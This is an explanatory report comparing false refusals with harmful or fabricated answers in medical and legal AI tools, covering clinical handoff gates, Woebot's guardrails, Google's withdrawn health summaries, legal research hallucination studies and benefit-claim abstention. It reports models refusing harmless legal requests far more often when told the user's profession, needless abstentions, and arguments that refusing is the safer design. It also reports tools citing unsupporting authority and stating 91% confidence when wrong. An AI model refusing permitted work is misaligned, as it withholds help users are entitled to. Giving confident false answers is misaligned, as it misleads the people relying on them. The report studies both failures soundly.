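With a handoff, models can have the same violation rate but answer very different shares of cases. In 2,935 scenarios based on patient records from three hospitals, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both had a violation rate of 0% with a handoff, but the larger model delivered 98% of its answers and the smaller one about 36%. The smaller model would have sent nearly 1,900 cases to clinicians, compared with about 60 for the larger one. Without a handoff, the violation rate was about 65%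 for the smaller model and 2.4% for the larger one.

Some of these refusals are formatting failures. Extra training of the 8-billion-parameter model damaged its ability to follow the required format but left its clinical reasoning intact. Adding 400 training examples of the right format solved the problem. Operators who see refusals rise after an update should check for formatting failures before blaming the model's medical knowledge.

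An answer can also follow the rules and still be wrong. An emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from the larger model without knowing what the gate had decided. Of the 30 answers the gate had passed, five were potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an inappropriate drug. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of harmful answers runs from 7% to 34%, but even the lower figure is well above the 0% violation rate.

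In the 20 cases where the system withheld its answer, the user would have seen only a message to consult a provider. The physician found none of these messages harmful, but all 20 lacked critical information. The physician did not judge the suppressed drafts, so the review doesn't show how many of the 20 were false refusals.

### Woebot's guardrails

*Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Woebot, a chatbot that guides people through mental health exercises. In October 2023, Woebot's maker assigned 81 adults to a version that used a language model and 79 to one that used prewritten replies, and gave each person access for two weeks.

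The new version checked both the user's messages and the model's replies. If a classifier detected talk of self-harm or violence, the message never reached the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines. Another classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and the software checked its output for banned words.

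After the trial, the study team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.14%, or somewhat more because many replies came from the same person. The company's own staff did the review. The trial also excluded people at high risk of suicide, so the guardrails could face harder cases in public use.

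Users seem to have lost little. Average satisfaction was 23.5 with the language model and 24.0 without it, though the trial was too small to rule out modest differences. The new version correctly reflected users' problems back to them 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the old one.

These guardrails mainly enforce policies, and the review didn't check whether replies were true. It also covered only text the model had generated, so it couldn't count people whose harmless messages a classifier had diverted. Such diversions are the equivalent of false refusals here.

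### Google's withdrawn health summaries

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above some search results. In January 2026 it removed several about health after a Guardian investigation. Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that one summary gave false information about liver tests. It listed normal ranges without allowing for sex, age, ethnicity or nationality, so people with serious liver disease could have concluded that their results were healthy.

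Google withdrew the summaries only for certain health questions, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Two of them asked for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". The Guardian found that "lft reference range" could still bring up a summary, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Hours after the report appeared, none of the tested variations did. Blocking particular wordings is quick but protects only people who use them.

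People who lost the summary still had the ordinary search results, so this refusal hurt them less than one from a chatbot with nothing else to offer. But Google still invited them to put the same question to AI Mode, its search chatbot, which could have given a similar answer. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google told reporters it acts when summaries lack context but doesn't comment on individual removals. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell how many correct summaries it has withdrawn along with the wrong ones.

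### Whether a refusal leads to better care

Supporters of strict gates can argue that a refusal is safe in medicine because it sends people to a doctor. This argument is strongest when the product itself connects the patient with a doctor, as g-AMIE does. If a message only recommends seeing a doctor, the patient still has to find one. In the alprazolam scenario, the patient had already tried and was asking because of a six-week delay.

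There is also evidence that ordinary users lose little when a chatbot won't help. Gringras cites a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which people who used language models did no better than those who didn't, although the models alone identified 94.9% of the conditions. In the experiment on how to express doubt in answers to medical questions, people without AI were no less accurate than those who saw its answers. But both results describe the average participant, and refusals most harm people with no other source of help.

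Doctors seem to have more to lose from false refusals than the public does. In the revised NOHARM study, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, using different resources for different cases. According to AMBOSS, AI assistance improved their plans even though they often ignored useful suggestions. A false refusal in a hospital tool therefore removes a measured benefit, while the benefit to the public is less certain.

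Sending everyone to a doctor also does harm, because needless visits take up appointments that sicker people need. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test of medical models, penalises a model 7 points for missing a serious illness and 1 point for escalating a harmless one. Under the cost rule for thresholds, these weights favour escalation when the chance of a serious illness is above 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%. The company chose the 7-to-1 ratio itself. Where appointments are scarce, a needless escalation does more harm, so the cut-off should be higher.

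None of these studies followed real patients after a refusal to see whether they reached a doctor, how long it took or whether they asked another chatbot. An operator could find out by contacting a random sample of users, with their consent, a few days after a refusal. US guidance on medical devices sets no separate measure for false refusals, so collecting these figures would be voluntary. If most of those users had seen a clinician in time, the operator could justify a strict threshold. If many had given up or found the same wrong answer elsewhere, it should spend more on correcting drafts and on staff who can take over.

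## Law: wrong citations against unnecessary refusals

A legal answer normally cites an authority, such as a statute or an earlier court decision. The citation is wrong if the authority doesn't exist or doesn't support the point. After an unnecessary refusal, the lawyer usually has to do some extra searching. A lawyer can look up a citation before relying on it, but a wrong citation that nobody checks can end up in a court filing.

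### Commercial research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the companies' AI tools between March and May 2024. They also tested GPT-4 without any documents to search.

The researchers registered their 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't choose questions they knew the tools would fail. Some came from bar exams, and others concerned points on which federal courts disagree. Twenty-two had a false premise, including a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

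The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, didn't address the question or gave a correct answer without a citation.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
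| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same number of questions. But Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, gave only 74 complete answers, and 34 of them (46%) were wrong. Its complete answers were hardly more reliable than those of GPT-4, which attempted nearly every question. A gate that withheld answers at random would also reduce the number of answers without making the rest more reliable, although these two systems differ in more than how often they refuse. The 46% would be lower if correct answers without a citation counted as complete, but the published counts don't separate those from refusals.

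Many of the refusals had more to do with missing documents than with low confidence. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own legal editors, not court decisions. It gave no complete answer to any of the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, and lowering a confidence threshold would not have helped.

The wording of a refusal also affected the results. On the 22 questions with a false premise, the graders accepted a reply that the tool could find no relevant authority, but they counted a stock refusal as incomplete. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete replies to 20 of these questions and hallucinated on one.

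Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. If so, this control removes the citation but keeps the false claim, which makes the error harder to find.

Citing authority that didn't apply, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI described a legal standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real decision that described the old standard and hadn't been overturned. A gate that only compares a draft with its source could pass this answer. To catch the error, the gate would also have to check whether later decisions had changed the rule.

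### Objections and newer evidence

Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower hallucination rate. A legal blog that LLRX quotes points out that the companies did not publish their internal data. Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they released their first results.

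The questions were deliberately hard and not a sample of what lawyers usually ask, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The companies have also released newer products, LexisNexis' Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel in August 2025.

Court cases show that errors still occur with newer tools, but not how often. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, though the authorities it cited were real. Demir describes an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

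*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems that answer questions from legal texts. Each system paired one of two search methods with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5 and two open models. The systems answered 149 questions on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code.

Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the law. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code, 8%, but its rate on the GDPR was 20%. The exact rates need some caution because a stricter measure, which should count only contradicted claims, gives 17% for this system on the civil code, more than the 8% for all unsupported claims.

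Many of the faulty answers were mostly sound. This system's answers about the GDPR contained about 18 claims each, and half of the 30 faulty ones had only one unsupported claim. Checking each claim separately may therefore suit these systems better than withholding whole answers.

In a further set of questions by a legal expert, the same system still hallucinated on 8 of 26 GDPR questions with a false premise (31%), compared with 16% of general research questions. Das and colleagues don't report how often the systems declined to answer, so we can't tell whether a low hallucination rate came with more refusals.

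### When the right holding is missing

Demir measured both kinds of error on a question set called CaseHOLD. Each question contains a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the holding (what the court decided in the earlier case) removed. The model has to pick the right holding from five options.

Demir used all 5,314 test questions and added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, making the sixth option correct. Demir compared four decision models with six generative models, which write out their choice.

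| Model | Type | Right on the original questions | Chose a holding when none was right | Rejected all holdings when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| Perplexity | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
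| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

Perplexity's model and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost equally accurate on the original questions, but Perplexity's model chose a wrong holding much more often when the right one was missing. A test without missing answers would not have revealed this difference.

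Jev was the most cautious model, but its caution did little to reduce wrong citations overall. Across all 5,314 questions, the published rates imply that Jev made about 960 wrong citations and Gemini about 995. Jev chose fewer wrong holdings than Gemini when none was right, but more when the right one was on the list. Jev also abstained needlessly more often, rejecting lists that contained the right holding about 955 times, compared with about 155 for Gemini.

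A model's probabilities can also be more useful than its choices suggest. Perplexity's model seldom chose "none", but its probability for that option was the best of the four at distinguishing the two kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.89. With a threshold that rejected 4.2% of answerable questions, the same share as Gemini rejected, it would have recognised 57.7% of the questions without a right holding. Gemini recognised 62.2%, at about 55 times the cost.

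Stated confidence was a poor warning of errors. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91% when it chose a holding even though none of the options was right.

Demir tested mostly cheap models, at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models or longer reasoning might do better. Replacing the right holding also simulates only one way authority can be missing. In practice, a court may have overruled the case, or the case may come from the wrong jurisdiction.

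### Requiring two models to agree

Demir also tested a gate that accepts Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model picks the same option. If they disagree, the question goes to a person. The second model adds about 1% to the cost.

On the 3,720 questions Demir kept for this test, the gate reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. Needless reviews, in which a person has to check even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct results hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.0%.

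The 9.4% is a share of all questions, not of the citations that users receive. The published figures imply that the gate delivers a citation for at most about 65% of questions, so at least 14% of delivered citations are still wrong, compared with about 24% without the gate.

The benefit also depends on how often the right holding is missing. Demir removed it from 31% of questions. If a product's search misses the right holding less often than that, the gate will prevent fewer wrong citations and cause more needless reviews.

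### How much worse a wrong citation is

Demir compares ways of combining models by their total penalty, *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews, which uses the same weights as the cost rule for thresholds. Besides the agreement gate, Demir tested a veto, which blocks an answer if the decision model gives "none" a high probability. In a third set-up, the decision model answers when its confidence is high and passes other questions to the generative model.

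With *k* = 1, the decision model d1-ultra does nearly as well on its own as any combination, at a thirtieth of Gemini's cost. With *k* = 5, every pair of models does best with some combination of the two. With *k* = 10, the best approach for most pairs sends more than half of the questions to review and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less.

The next table applies the formula to 100 questions. The last row assumes that a person reviews every question without making mistakes. About 69 of these reviews are needless, because the right holding was on the list for those questions.

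| | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 | Cost at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Gemini and Perplexity must agree | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| A person checks everything | 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The agreement gate is worth using only if *k* is between about 1.1 and 6. Below that range, Gemini alone is better, and above it, having a person check everything is better. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research, and the values 1, 5 and 10 are only illustrations.

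The value of *k* depends on how carefully the lawyer checks. Suppose a needless review takes ten minutes. If the lawyer reads every cited case, a wrong citation also takes about ten minutes to deal with, and *k* is about 1. If the lawyer misses one wrong citation in ten, and each miss leads to 20 hours of hearings and corrections, a wrong citation takes an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 129 minutes, and *k* is about 13.

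### Wrong citations in court

Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. Demir reports that it listed 2,203 on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most of the filings came from lawyers or people representing themselves, but some of the errors were in judges' orders.

In 933 of these matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Software that only checks whether a case exists would not have caught those errors.

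The database gives no error rate, because it doesn't count filings where AI caused no problem. It also omits errors that nobody noticed. Part of the increase in 2026 may come from wider use of AI and closer checking by courts. Unnecessary refusals leave no false citation for a court to find, so the database can't show how many people lost a claim because a tool declined to answer.

Courts have responded to wrong citations by imposing fines and legal fees and by referring lawyers to professional bodies. These penalties raise *k* for anyone who files a wrong citation. Texas has proposed a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

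### Small models and criminal cases

Many law firms and courts can't send confidential files to an outside service, so some run small models on their own computers. These models can learn to abstain. Before training, the open model Qwen3-8B rejected all the holdings in 58% of Demir's answerable questions. Demir then trained it for about 90 minutes on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions, without giving it the right answers. After training, the model rejected all the holdings in 25% of the answerable questions, close to Jev's rate, and chose a holding in 31% of the questions where none was right.

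Small models may also refuse because of a request's subject. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as violence and sex. They repeated each request with an introduction in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court.

The introductions multiplied refusals by 2 to 20 in three of the models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without an introduction and did not refuse significantly more or fewer with one. In medicine, by contrast, Gringras found that models withheld less from people who said they were doctors.

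Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of criminal judgments by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The table shows how often each model refused with and without the supreme court introduction.

| Model | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 69.0% | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% |
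| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% |

These look like policy refusals rather than abstentions, because the information was in the paragraph and stating the user's job didn't make the task harder. A model can be prone to one and not the other. Before training, Qwen3-8B was far too quick to reject a list of holdings, but it refused almost none of the criminal judgments.

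To reduce such refusals, an operator can remove the statement about the user's role or choose another model. The operator should also test the model with the exact instructions and language it will use, since a test without the introduction would have missed most of Llama's refusals in English.

### Benefit claims with missing facts

An abstention can be useful in itself if it identifies which fact someone needs to find. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to study this in unemployment benefit claims.

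Suppose a worker quits after the employer cuts the hourly wage from $35 to $25. Under Colorado's rules, the worker qualifies for unemployment benefits only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it. If the file doesn't show whether the worker objected, the official should ask before deciding.

The researchers wrote 250 questions and left essential facts out of 56% of them. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and official guidance. With an ordinary instruction to answer, the systems recognised an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the claimant.

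The researchers then told the models to check each requirement and to reply "inconclusive" if an essential fact was missing. They also developed a method called SPEC, which divides the work into steps:

1. The software retrieves the rules that apply to the claim.
2. A model lists everything those rules require.
3. The model compares the list with the stated facts and marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed.
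4. In a separate review, the model rechecks these marks and decides whether any missing fact could change the outcome.
5. If one could, the system names the missing fact and makes no decision. Otherwise it decides the claim.

| System | Right on complete cases | Right on incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, ordinary instruction | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instruction | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary instruction | 84% | 8% |
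| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instruction | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SPEC | 89% | 89% |

The detailed instruction made GPT 5.2 worse on complete cases. If all errors count equally, that instruction is still the better choice when more than about 22% of claims lack an essential fact, because the gain on those claims is 60 percentage points and the loss on the others is 17. An agency whose files are usually complete would do better with the ordinary instruction.

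SPEC largely avoided this trade-off, and the separate review was important. When the researchers merged the review with the preceding step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70%. The method needs several model calls per claim, which makes it more expensive. The test cases were also cleaner than real ones, where facts may be ambiguous or disputed rather than missing.

### People without a lawyer

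From 2000 to 2019, 27% of US federal civil cases involved at least one party without a lawyer. In state courts, about three quarters of some 20 million civil cases a year do. Lou and Shin (2026) cite these figures in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* and argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well AI will serve people without lawyers. Benchmark questions are clear and contain the relevant facts, while someone without legal training may leave out a crucial fact or bury it in a long story.

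Lou and Shin tested part of this argument by adding typing mistakes or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law questions. Accuracy generally fell, though not always. They used three small, old OpenAI models and counted only right answers, so the test doesn't show whether the models abstained more or guessed more.

Das and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model matters. For the civil code, they compared questions typical of citizens with those typical of legal experts. With word-matching search, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 80% of the citizens' questions and 26% of the experts', while GPT-5 hallucinated on 3% and 12%. But these citizens' questions were clearly worded and mostly asked for facts, so they don't test how the models handle the muddled accounts that worry Lou and Shin.

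Someone without a lawyer is also less able to notice a wrong answer. A lawyer can read the cited decision and check whether a later court overruled it. A tenant facing eviction may not know how to do either, and may trust an answer more because it cites a case.

That seems to call for a stricter gate, but a refusal can also do more harm to the tenant. Suppose the tenant asks how long they have to respond to an eviction notice. If a refusal causes them to miss the deadline, it does as much harm as a wrong date would have. Then *k* is 1, and under the cost rule the product should deliver any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

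If the refusal instead connects the tenant with a court help desk that replies the same day, it does them little harm. If a wrong date is then 20 times as harmful as a false refusal, the cut-off rises to about 95%. An operator that offers this kind of help can justify a much stricter gate than one whose product only tells the tenant to consult a lawyer.
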